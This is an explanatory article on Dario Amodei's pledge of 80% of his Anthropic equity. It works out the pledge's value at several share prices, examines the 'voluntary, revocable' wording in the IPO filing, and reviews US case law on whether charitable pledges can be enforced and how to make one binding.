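# Dario Amodei's pledge of 80% of his Anthropic equity: revocability and donor-advised funds

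## What did Dario Amodei pledge, and what is it worth?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. He and his six co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes, though they can still withdraw the pledge. At the company's November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share, Amodei's pledge is worth about $16 billion, and the seven founders' pledges total about $112 billion.

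Amodei came to AI from academic research. At Google he and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, began "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that tried to connect abstract worries about AI to the machine learning of the day. At OpenAI he started the safety team, where he and several colleagues scaled up early language models. The founders recount this history in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation released by the company. In January 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to set up Anthropic: his sister Daniela (now its president and the chair of its board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Olah. In the film, one of them recalls arguing for a nonprofit devoted to safety research instead. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Amodei as saying of the early days, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

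Founder equity is a founder's ownership stake in a company. Founders usually get it when the company is worth very little, and it becomes valuable only if the company grows. Amodei holds most of his as shares, either directly or through trusts. The rest is pay: options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units, which vest, or turn into shares, on a schedule as long as he stays at the company. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, found that all seven founders have the same number of options and the same number of units about to vest, in line with Anthropic's policy of paying every co-founder the same. Their total stakes are also nearly equal, which is unusual among start-ups, so dividing a press figure for "the founders' pledge" by seven gives a fair idea of Amodei's part.

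Anthropic shares did not trade on a stock exchange until November 2026, so the best evidence of what the stakes were worth before then was the price investors paid in private funding rounds. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). The valuation had reached $183 billion by that December and $965 billion by May 2026. On 1 June, the company confidentially submitted a draft of its registration statement, the document that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a public share sale (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026; hereafter "the filing"), followed on 26 October. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the stock began trading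 on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. When the offering closed on 20 November, it totaled 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

### When he made the pledge, and why

The pledge became widely known in January 2026, but the founders had made it well before that. In February 2023, Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2023) that he would explore working directly on AI safety. In the discussion under that post, he disclosed as a conflict of interest that she had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He was still deciding what role to take when he wrote this, so her pledge very probably existed by the spring of 2023.

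Dario Amodei probably made his pledge at about the same time as his sister, although the date of hers doesn't quite establish the date of his. In *Building Anthropic*, the founders describe the pledge as something they did together. One of them remembers "the 80% pledge thing" as a proposal that everybody immediately accepted, and another attributes it to the same sense of duty that led them to start the company.

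Amodei's best-known statement of the pledge is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long essay on the risks of powerful AI, where he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". He published the essay on 26 January 2026, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. He gave the pledge only half a sentence and named no recipients or timetable, but he made a fairly full argument for why rich people in technology should give.

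Amodei expects AI to displace a great deal of paid work while producing enormous wealth, and he argues that wealthy individuals "have an obligation to help solve this problem". He criticises a "cynical and nihilistic" view, common in his own industry, that philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless. In response, he credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against AIDS, with saving tens of millions of lives.

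He then turns to concentrated wealth as a danger in itself. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If AI removes that need, ordinary people lose their economic leverage, and a small group with huge fortunes can in effect control government policy. For scale, he cites John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune was about 2% of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had already passed that, with roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He argues that Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie at least felt they owed something to the society that had made them rich, and he wants that attitude revived.

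In the same pages, Amodei writes that a problem of this size will ultimately need government intervention. He names progressive taxation as the natural response and treats private measures, including his own, as ways to buy time. The pledge also only partly addresses the worry about concentrated power. He wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. A single special share carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes and belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) finds that a founder can keep a say in that share by holding just 2% of the ordinary voting stock he or she had at the listing, so Amodei could give away the full 80% and still keep his say.

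In the October 2026 filing, Anthropic restated the founders' pledge as "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic", whereas Amodei had written "80% of our wealth" in his essay. The narrower wording matches what Karnofsky wrote in 2023, so it is probably the original and the essay a loose paraphrase. The two amounts are nearly the same for someone whose fortune is almost all Anthropic stock, but they differ more as he sells shares and holds the proceeds in cash or other investments.

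### Working out the value

The filing includes a table of share ownership as of 30 September 2026. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the founders' holdings from it. Amodei had 240,637,980 shares, about 1.4% of the company. That count includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units due to vest within 60 days. The seven co-founders' stakes ranged from 231.8 million shares (McCandlish) to 244.2 million (Brown) and totaled about 1.69 billion.

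Eighty percent of Amodei's holding is 192.5 million shares, and 80% of the seven holdings combined is about 1.35 billion shares. Valuing them requires choosing a share price.

The last private price works out to about $58.90 per common share. In the funding round of May and June 2026, investors paid $589.0095 for each share of a new class of preferred stock. Anthropic split its common stock ten for one on 17 September, so each of those preferred shares now converts into ten common shares. As Lichtenberg points out, this price is a rough guide at best, because preferred stock has rights that common shares lack.

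The stock has had a market price since the listing, and that price fell over the first three days of trading. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17, and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

| Price per share | Where the price comes from | Amodei's 80% | All seven founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 | Last private round, adjusted for the split | $11.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
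| $83.00 | Public offer price, 18 November | $16.0 billion | $111.9 billion |
| $97.17 | Close on 19 November | $18.7 billion | $131.0 billion |
| $87.64 | Close on 23 November | $16.9 billion | $118.2 billion |

Each $1 change in the share price thus changes the value of Amodei's pledge by about $193 million. The day after Amodei published his essay, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reported that Forbes put each founder's net worth at about $3.7 billion, which would have made each pledge worth about $3 billion. Ten months later, Amodei's pledge, still 80%, was worth more than five times as much. The 20% he would keep comes to about $4 billion at the offer price, more than Forbes's January estimate of his entire net worth.

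A few small adjustments apply. The options are worth less than full shares because Amodei has to pay to exercise them, but they make up under 1% of his holding. Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which leaves Amodei with about 237 million shares. If the pledge covers only the equity he still has, the sale reduced the pledge by about $224 million at the offer price. If it covers his wealth, as the essay says, 80% of the proceeds should also go to charity.

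The ownership table also lists 4.6 million shares beside Amodei's name that no longer belong to him because they are in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity to which a donor gives assets irrevocably and then recommends grants. Lichtenberg left these shares out of the 240.6 million, and the figures above also exclude them. Counting them toward the 80% would reduce what Amodei still has to give by less than a million shares, or about $76 million at $83 a share.

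These sums are share counts multiplied by the price on a given day, not forecasts of what charities will receive. Amodei may give the stock away over many years, at prices nobody knows yet.

### Anthropic's other charitable pools

Reports on Anthropic's giving often mention the founders' pledge alongside two other pools of stock, which are easy to add to it by mistake. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to the company. Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, equal to 5% of its fully diluted shares, a count that includes stock the company may still have to issue. That stake was worth about $50 billion at the last private price and $70 billion at the offer price. The board can add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% over a set baseline. The company has suggested large donations to established nonprofits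 and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI, but has not given a timetable. Although Amodei runs Anthropic, the fund's shares did not come from his holding and do not count toward his pledge.

The remaining pool consists of stock pledged by employees and the shares Anthropic adds to match it. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that this pool and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. The estimate excludes the founders, so the $156 billion includes none of the stock that Amodei and his colleagues promised.

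Another widely reported figure probably does include the founders' pledges. In ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic put the portion of its shares dedicated to the "public good" at roughly 20%. The Public Benefit Fund accounts for 5 percentage points of that, and TechCrunch estimates that employees' pledges and the company's match add a little under 5 more. The founders' 1.35 billion shares are about 8% of the company, and without them the total falls far short of 20%. If the figure does include them, about two fifths of it consists of pledges that Anthropic calls "voluntary, revocable" in the filing.

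## What does Anthropic's October 2026 filing say about the pledge?

Anthropic describes the pledge in a part of the filing titled "Our Commitment to Public Benefit". It says the co-founders "have each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" in the company to "philanthropic causes" (quoted by Sataua). But it calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted by Canelakes) and says they create no legally binding obligations. The timing, amounts and recipients of the gifts are undecided, and the founders may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other philanthropic vehicles. Taken literally, these terms leave Amodei free to give 80% of his shares, some other proportion, or none.

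### What each clause allows

The word "each" makes these seven separate promises. If another founder withdraws, Amodei's pledge stands, and he does not have to make up the difference.

"Dedicate" is looser than "donate", the word Amodei used in January, because a person can dedicate shares to a purpose and still own them. "Philanthropic" is also loose because, unlike "charitable", it has no settled meaning in US tax law. Investing in a company that makes cheap vaccines might count as philanthropic, and so might paying for political advocacy, although neither would normally earn a charitable tax deduction.

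Because the pledge is revocable, Amodei can withdraw all of it or reduce it, say from 80% to 50%. The wording that Sataua and Canelakes quote doesn't require him to give a reason or tell the public. Each completed gift, meaning a transfer that has taken effect and that he can no longer take back, reduces the part of the pledge that he could still withdraw.

Anthropic's statement that the pledge is not a legal obligation covers a slightly different case, in which Amodei neither withdraws the pledge nor gives the shares. As Anthropic describes the pledge, nobody would have a claim against him, but a court would decide that under the law on charitable promises, not by the company's description.

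Because the pledge has no deadline, Amodei could give everything next year, spread the gifts over decades, or leave the shares to charity in his will. The pledge is also very hard to break, because at any point in his life he could truthfully say that he still meant to keep it.

The filing leaves the amounts open even though the pledge names a percentage, which is odd. Anthropic probably meant that nobody can know in advance the dollar value or how much each recipient will get. But the wording also allows a total below 80%, so the percentage is closer to a target than a guaranteed minimum.

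The list of vehicles affects when a gift counts. A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and controls. It faces stricter tax rules than other charities and must pay out money every year. If Amodei moved 192.5 million shares into a foundation he chaired, he would have fulfilled the pledge that day, even though working charities might wait years for most of the money. They could wait even longer if he used a donor-advised fund, which, as Canelakes points out, has no annual payout requirement.

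"Other philanthropic vehicles" could include a limited liability company (LLC), which does not have to be a charity. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is an LLC that Anthropic owns outright. If Amodei put his shares in an LLC that he owned outright, he could say he had dedicated them to philanthropy, but it would be hard to call the transfer a gift.

### Later versions of the filing

The October text was a draft. A company can amend its registration statement until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares it effective, and Anthropic warned on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic then amended it three times. The first amendment, on 2 November, mainly updated the accounts to the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second, on 10 November, added the price range and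 share counts. Anthropic filed the third, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November, the day before it set the final price.

The passage on the pledge probably stayed the same through all this. Canelakes still used the "voluntary, revocable" wording on 23 November, five days after the date of the final prospectus, but this is fairly weak evidence because she took the words from the October filing. Any late change would matter because investors' legal rights depend on the version in force when the shares went on sale.

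Anthropic's October filing named the seven founders as sellers but left blank how many shares each would sell. The amendments filled that gap, which bears on the pledge. By 10 November the total was 23,648,646 shares, at an expected price of $70 to $78, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). That is 3,378,378 shares per founder, the number each went on to sell. At $74, the middle of the range, each founder's shares would bring in almost exactly $250 million, so the founders had probably settled on a round sum. The final price of $83 raised it to about $280 million.

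### From "wealth" to "personal equity"

In January, Amodei wrote about giving away 80% of the founders' "wealth", which includes more than their Anthropic equity. The two amounts are close today but could differ widely in ten years.

Suppose Amodei gives away 80% of his stake, worth $16 billion at the offer price, then sells the remaining $4 billion of stock and invests the proceeds. If those investments grow to $10 billion, he has still kept a pledge of 80% of his Anthropic equity. Whether he has kept a pledge of 80% of his wealth is less clear, because he did not say in January when to measure it. If the measure is everything he has given away or kept, his gifts are $16 billion of $26 billion, or about 62%, and he would have to give another $4.8 billion to reach 80%.

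The narrower wording could look like a retreat, but the 2023 disclosure of Daniela Amodei's pledge suggests that the founders never meant "wealth" literally.

A pledge of equity is easier for outsiders to check than a pledge of wealth, because Anthropic publishes the number of shares its chief executive owns, while nobody outside his household and his advisers can add up everything he owns. Three weeks after Anthropic published the filing, however, Ortutay (2026) still used the broader wording, writing in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the founders had committed to donate 80% of their wealth.

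### What is the 80% measured from?

Even "personal equity in Anthropic" does not settle how many shares Amodei has pledged. The biggest gap concerns shares that he sells before he gives. Suppose he sells half of his 240.6 million shares at $83, for about $10 billion before tax, and only then starts giving. The wording fits at least three ways of working out what he should give:

| What he gives | Value at $83 a share | Value if the price later doubles to $166 |
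|---|---|---|
| 80% of the number of shares he held before selling | $16.0 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 80% of the shares he still holds | $8.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 80% of the shares he still holds, plus 80% of the sale proceeds | $16.0 billion | $24.0 billion |

If the pledge covers only Amodei's remaining shares, selling half of his stake first would halve the pledge and leave him with $12 billion instead of $4 billion. Selling the entire stake first would reduce the pledge to zero.

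Measuring the 80% from his original holding closes that gap, but the pledge could then require more than he has. At $166 a share, his remaining stock and $10 billion in cash would total about $30 billion, while 80% of the original number of shares would cost $32 billion.

Counting 80% of the proceeds along with 80% of the remaining shares avoids both problems. It is also the closest of the three readings to what Amodei wrote in January, so it is probably the fairest, but the quoted wording does not commit him to it.

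So far, little money depends on the answer, because Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his holding in the offering.

Options and restricted stock units make little difference either. At $83 a share, Amodei's stock units are worth $53 million and his options at most $181 million, before subtracting the exercise price, which Lichtenberg notes is missing from the ownership table. Leaving both out would reduce the pledge by at most $188 million, or just over 1%. The table may understate his options and units, since under SEC rules it includes only those he can turn into shares within 60 days.

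Later awards raise the same question on a smaller scale. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* that Amodei's total pay for 2025 was $17,958,298. Subtracting his salary and the cost of items such as personal security leaves at most $13.3 million in stock and options. Eighty percent of that is about $11 million, which is very small compared with $16 billion. But boards sometimes give the chief executives of listed companies far larger awards, and one of those could make the question important.

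It is not entirely clear which holdings count as "personal." Lichtenberg reports that Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband, and her pledge may or may not cover them. It would be similarly unclear whether Dario Amodei's pledge covers any shares he holds in trust for other people. The founders' special voting share falls outside the pledge because the Founder LLC owns it. That share also has no economic rights, so it would be worth nothing to a charity.

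This wording is Anthropic's description of a promise that Amodei made personally. If the founders have written down fuller terms among themselves, those terms would be a better guide to what he promised than the prospectus summary. The summary also does not prevent him from making part of the pledge irrevocable at any time by completing a gift.

### Why would a company print such a disclaimer?

Securities law gives a company good reasons to add this kind of disclaimer, whatever its founders intend. The main one is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, as they would in an ordinary securities fraud case. The company has very few defences. Its directors and the executives who sign the document can also be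 personally liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care to check it. As a director and the chief executive, Amodei is in both groups.

By disclosing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, Anthropic removed most of the basis for a possible investor claim. If the filing had mentioned the 80% without this disclosure, some investors would have assumed that the founders were bound to give the shares away. If Amodei later changed his mind and the stock fell, those investors could have argued that Anthropic had hidden his freedom to do so, though they would still have had to persuade a court that this would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

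The disclaimer protects Anthropic only if its description of the founders' intent was true at the time. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion the speaker does not hold can be a false statement. There is no sign that Amodei had already decided in October to keep his shares, but if he had, the same reasoning implies that calling the pledge an expression of his intent would have been false, even with the disclaimer.

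In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that generally protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings. It excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it in this filing. It might not have covered the pledge anyway, because the law defines forward-looking statements mainly in terms of a company's finances and operations, not a founder's plans for his own shares.

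That leaves an older, judge-made rule called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a prediction from being misleading. In the best-known case, bondholders of Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued over a prospectus in which the owners said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1993 because the prospectus also warned in detail that the casino might not earn enough. Boilerplate warnings are not enough under the rule. A lawyer with the rule in mind would therefore want the filing to spell out each way the gifts were uncertain, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

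Investors also have a financial interest in the pledge. The seven founders have pledged about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 980 million that Anthropic priced for the public offering on 18 November, according to Canelakes. Charities often sell donated stock to pay for their work, and the prospect of large sales can hold down the share price. A firm schedule of gifts would therefore help investors decide whether to buy. Anthropic left the timing and amounts open, which avoided suggesting either that these shares would soon be for sale or that the founders would keep them.

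Much smaller founder sales drew attention within a week of the listing. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, criticised how the $280 million sales looked but accepted that nobody could determine the founders' motives. His headline is misleading about the order of events, because the founders sold at the $83 offer price, which was final before public trading began, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

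The stock first closed below that price on 24 November, at $81.91. Buyers can recover damages under section 11 only for losses below the offer price, so they had little to sue for while the stock traded above it.

Anthropic also had reason to separate the founders' promises from its own. Its programme for matching employees' donations produced $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Without them, the quarter's $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. After charges that large, investors would want to know that Anthropic isn't also responsible for the founders' far larger pledges, because those shares belong to the founders.

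These reasons explain why such a disclaimer is useful, but they do not show why Anthropic chose this wording or how firmly Amodei intends to give. A careful lawyer would recommend much the same text whether a founder was certain to give or had doubts. The lack of a legal commitment was also not new in 2026, since Daniela Amodei's pledge was not legally binding in 2023.

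## Could anyone enforce the pledge in court?

Almost certainly no one could enforce the pledge in court as it stands. Amodei has promised nothing to any particular charity, nobody gave him anything in return, and Anthropic has said publicly that he can change his mind. But American courts enforce some charitable pledges, and Amodei could make his binding fairly easily.

A gift takes legal effect when the donor hands over the property. Until then it is only a promise, and courts generally enforce a promise only if it is part of a contract. The usual test is consideration, meaning something the person making the promise asked for and got in return. If a man promises his niece $10,000 to paint his house and she paints it, she can sue for the money, but she can't if he promised it only because he is fond of her, even if he meant it sincerely.

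American courts have long stretched contract law to enforce charitable pledges because they thought private philanthropy was worth protecting (Abely, 2022, *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*).

### Exchange and reliance

A charity can enforce a pledge by showing that it gave the donor something in exchange, even something worth far less than the gift. A promise to name a building after the donor is enough, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *An Introduction to Charitable Pledges*. Without an exchange, the charity can try to claim promissory estoppel by showing that it relied on the pledge in a way the donor should have expected, for example by hiring a builder.

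The best-known case about an exchange is the New York Court of Appeals' *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (1927). In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston signed a pledge of $5,000 to Allegheny College, due 30 days after her death. On the back she wrote that the gift "shall be known as the Mary Yates Johnston Memorial Fund" and would be used to educate students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, in December 1923, and the college set it aside for a scholarship. Seven months later she withdrew the pledge. After she died, the college sued her executor for the remaining $4,000 and won.

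Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to use Johnston's name whenever it announced the scholarship. Johnston had asked for this, so the duty was consideration for the whole $5,000. Cardozo added that New York also recognised reliance as a basis for enforcing charitable pledges, though he didn't need it here. Two of the seven judges dissented, including Judge Kellogg, who saw no reason to "strain ourselves" to turn what Johnston had called a gift into a trade. His reading of her note is probably the more natural one, so the case shows how far judges would go to help a college.

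The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reached the opposite result in *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989). During a long illness, a man told his rabbi on four or five visits, in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000. The synagogue planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him and put the money in its budget. He died without a will and without writing the promise down, and the synagogue sued his estate.

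The court found no exchange, because nothing showed that the planned library had led the man to make his promise. Johnston, by contrast, had asked for her memorial in writing. The court found no reliance either, because the budget entry only recorded money that the synagogue hoped to receive. The synagogue would have had a much better case if it had hired a builder, although the court left open whether it would ever enforce an oral promise of this kind.

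### A rule without exchange or reliance

The synagogue also asked the court to drop both requirements for charities. It cited section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law written by the American Law Institute, a private group of judges, professors and lawyers. A Restatement is influential, but it becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it.

Under Section 90(1), the general rule on reliance, a promise binds if the person making it should reasonably expect someone to act on it, someone does, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Section 90(2) makes an exception for a charitable subscription, or pledge, which is binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance".

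Read alone, section 90(2) would let a charity win with little more than the promise itself. Under the official comments, however, enforcement must still be necessary to avoid injustice, and a court can consider how formal the promise was and how much the charity relied on it. The Massachusetts court cited those comments in ruling against the synagogue. It assumed without deciding that section 90 applied, but found no injustice in refusing to enforce an oral promise when the synagogue had neither given anything in exchange nor relied on it. According to Abely, only Iowa and New Jersey seem to have adopted section 90(2) without qualification.

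Even in Iowa, the state most favourable to charities, a charity needs an offer or promise, not "a mere statement of intent", as Abely puts it. LexPlug's *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co* summarises a 1974 case about a telephone company that had told a fundraiser for the new Charles City College by letter that it had approved a contribution. The Iowa Supreme Court enforced the letter because it was unequivocal. But in the same year it ruled for another supporter of the college, who had stated on a form only that he intended to subscribe. Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "expressions" of intent, so Amodei would probably win a lawsuit over his pledge even in Iowa.

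### What California law requires

California law would probably govern a claim against Amodei. Anthropic has its main office in San Francisco and is incorporated in Delaware, but its state of incorporation matters little because the pledge is his own. Delaware's rule is also similar to California's. Abely quotes a 1954 Delaware decision that a bare promise to a charity is revocable until the charity has committed itself in reliance on it.

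California courts have historically required consideration to enforce a charitable pledge, according to the State Bar of California's *Charitable Pledges* (2009), a proposal for new legislation. They usually find it when donors give in return for one another's gifts, or when the charity commits itself to something such as a named scholarship. They have also enforced pledges where the charity took on significant costs in reliance, for example by starting construction. *Charitable Pledges* suggests that California might one day adopt the Restatement rule, but the state had not done so by 2009.

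In *First Trust & Savings Bank v. Coe College* (1935), a California Court of Appeal case, the charity had several of these arguments. Margaret Condit, a professor's widow in Pasadena, had promised Coe College in Iowa $2,500, due at her death, for a memorial fund to her husband. The college set up the fund and used her pledge, along with others, to persuade two large foundations to contribute. The court held that each of these acts was consideration. The signed document also helped the college, because California courts presume that a written instrument has consideration behind it and make the other side disprove it.

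The same court said it would not enforce a pledge that nobody has accepted or acted on and that is not one of many making up a total. It called such a pledge "a mere offer to make a gift", which the donor's death revokes. A living donor can also withdraw the offer before the charity accepts it, according to an earlier California decision, *Board of Home Missions & Church Extension v. Manley*.

The State Bar committee wanted to give donors a simpler way to bind themselves. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2237* (2010) would have made a promise to a charity enforceable without consideration, but only if the donor had stated in writing that he intended a binding legal obligation. The bill never became law (Park, 2015, *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges*). It wouldn't have affected Amodei's pledge, because Anthropic has stated in writing that no binding legal obligation is intended.

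### How Amodei's pledge fares

The words "have pledged to donate" in Amodei's January essay sound like a promise, but he didn't say whom he had promised. None of the more than one million charities in the United States could show that he had promised the money to it rather than to another.

The pledge also seems to lack consideration, meaning something Amodei asked for in return for his promise. It has brought him some goodwill and may have helped Anthropic to recruit, but there is no sign that he asked for anything in exchange.

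The remaining argument is that a charity relied on the pledge. Suppose a charity read the essay in January 2026 and hired more staff, months before Anthropic published its disclaimer. It would have to show that Amodei should have expected it to hire people because of half a sentence that didn't mention it. It would also have had some warning from Karnofsky's 2023 disclosure about Daniela Amodei's pledge. The argument has been close to hopeless since 26 October, because a charity can hardly say it reasonably relied on a promise that the donor's own company publicly calls revocable.

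### Who could bring the claim?

Anyone suing also needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A charity would normally have standing, but only if the promise was made to it. Other possible claimants are Amodei's co-founders, Anthropic's employees, its shareholders and a state attorney general.

The co-founders have the best argument of the four, though it is still weak. They took up the 80% proposal together, so each could claim to have promised in return for the others' promises. California courts have accepted that kind of reasoning. In *University of Southern California v. Bryson* (1929), a donor had signed a note on the express condition that others would sign similar notes to raise a million dollars for the university. The court thought this would supply consideration.

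But those donors were all paying into one fund at a named university, whereas the Anthropic founders have no common fund and each can give without the others. A court would also struggle to decide what to order, because the founders apparently never agreed on a recipient or a date. The best public evidence of what they agreed to is Anthropic's description of the pledges as revocable. Any founder who sued to enforce another's pledge would also be arguing that their own was binding.

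Employees may have joined Anthropic or pledged their own stock partly because of the founders' example. Section 90(1) covers reliance by a third person, so they might have a claim even though the promise was made to someone else. But an employee who took a well-paid job, or who gave shares to a charity of her choice, would struggle to show an injustice that only Amodei's gift could remedy.

Shareholders have an even weaker case, because the pledge is a promise about Amodei's property, not Anthropic's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's stock (about 24,100 shares at $83 each) sue over that duty, but the duty covers how directors run the company, not what Amodei does with his own shares. Even if a securities claim over the filing succeeded,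 the damages would go to investors rather than charity.

A state attorney general can sue to protect assets that already belong to a charity or that a trustee holds for charitable purposes. That power doesn't cover the shares Amodei has yet to give, because they are still his private property.

A dispute over the pledge might be more likely after Amodei's death. Johnston, Condit and the man in the Massachusetts case had all died before the charities went to court, and the opponents were their estates or heirs. Abely mentions that in 2016 Duke University claimed the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge from the estate of the energy executive Aubrey McClendon, then withdrew the claim. If Amodei died with the pledge in its present form, it would be at most a lapsed offer under the California rule. His executor would have to follow his will, and might have a duty to his heirs not to pay anything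 the will left out. Unless Amodei has already provided for these gifts in a will or trust, his family would be free to keep the shares.

### If he named a charity

The result could change quickly if Amodei dealt with one charity. Suppose he considers giving a vaccine research institute in California 1 million shares, worth $83 million at the offer price.

| What happens | Could the institute enforce it in California? |
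|---|---|
| Amodei says in a speech that he plans to give the shares | No. He has stated an intention, and the institute has given and done nothing |
| He signs a letter promising the shares, and the institute puts them in its budget | Probably not. The signed letter creates a presumption of consideration, but he could rebut it by showing that he got nothing in return |
| The letter asks the institute to name a laboratory after his parents, and it agrees | Very probably, because there is an exchange |
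| The letter asks for nothing, but the institute signs a $60 million building contract because of it, as he knew it would | Very probably, because the institute relied on the promise |
| The institute signs the same building contract, but the letter says that he can revoke the promise at any time | Probably not, because the institute knew the risk |

In Iowa or New Jersey, the signed letter might be enough to make the pledge enforceable, even without the laboratory or the building contract. In Massachusetts, the synagogue's case suggests that a budget entry would do little to make it enforceable.

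If the institute won because it had relied on the letter, it might get all the shares, not just its $60 million. The Restatement's comments note that in charitable cases based on reliance, courts do not consider whether partial enforcement would be appropriate. A donor can therefore owe the full amount of a pledge even if the charity has spent only part of it.

Even then, the institute would have a claim to 1 million of the 192.5 million shares that make up 80% of Amodei's holding, or about 0.5%. He could still withdraw his pledge of the rest. A pledge of this size would probably become binding piece by piece, as he made firm commitments to particular charities.

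### Ways to make it binding

Amodei could sign a contract with a charity. If that charity passes donations on to others, he could choose the causes later. Founders Pledge works roughly this way. Entrepreneurs sign a legally binding commitment to give a percentage of what they personally make when they sell their company, and choose the final recipients later. Founders Pledge is a definite party to the promise, and Amodei's pledge has no such party.

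Ordinary charities use similar terms. UC Irvine's *Pledge Form* has a "Binding Obligation" clause, in which the donor agrees that the university's foundation can enforce any unpaid part of the pledge. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is the best-known non-binding pledge. Its own description, which Park quotes, is "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract".

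In California, a clause like UC Irvine's might not be enough by itself to make a pledge enforceable, because the bill that would have made it enough never passed. The State Bar of California warns that stating that the donor has received "good and valuable consideration" creates, at best, a presumption that the other side can rebut. A careful lawyer would therefore want the charity to promise something real in return, such as a named programme, or would at least record that the charity will spend money in reliance on the pledge.

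An irrevocable trust would be firmer. Amodei would transfer the shares to a trustee, who would have to use them for the charitable purposes written into the trust, and the attorney general could sue if the trustee didn't. The document would have to say that the trust is irrevocable, because California law otherwise lets its creator revoke it.

The simplest solution is a completed gift, which leaves no promise to enforce. Amodei has already done this with the 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds. A donor who completes a gift of shares can still keep the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the filing's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote shares owned by charities.

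Amodei could also combine these methods, for example by putting half of the pledged shares in a trust now and leaving the rest revocable. A founder who worries about his own future resolve could use a binding promise to protect the gift from a later change of mind. But such a promise could also bind Amodei to a cause he chose in 2026 and later found to be a poor one. A contract with an organisation that can redirect the money reduces that risk without leaving him free to keep the shares.

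### How employees' pledges differ

Anthropic's employee donation programme is more like a contract. About half of the staff take part, according to Canelakes. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer employees one to one. These terms are in the plan documents, which Anthropic filed as exhibit 10.7.

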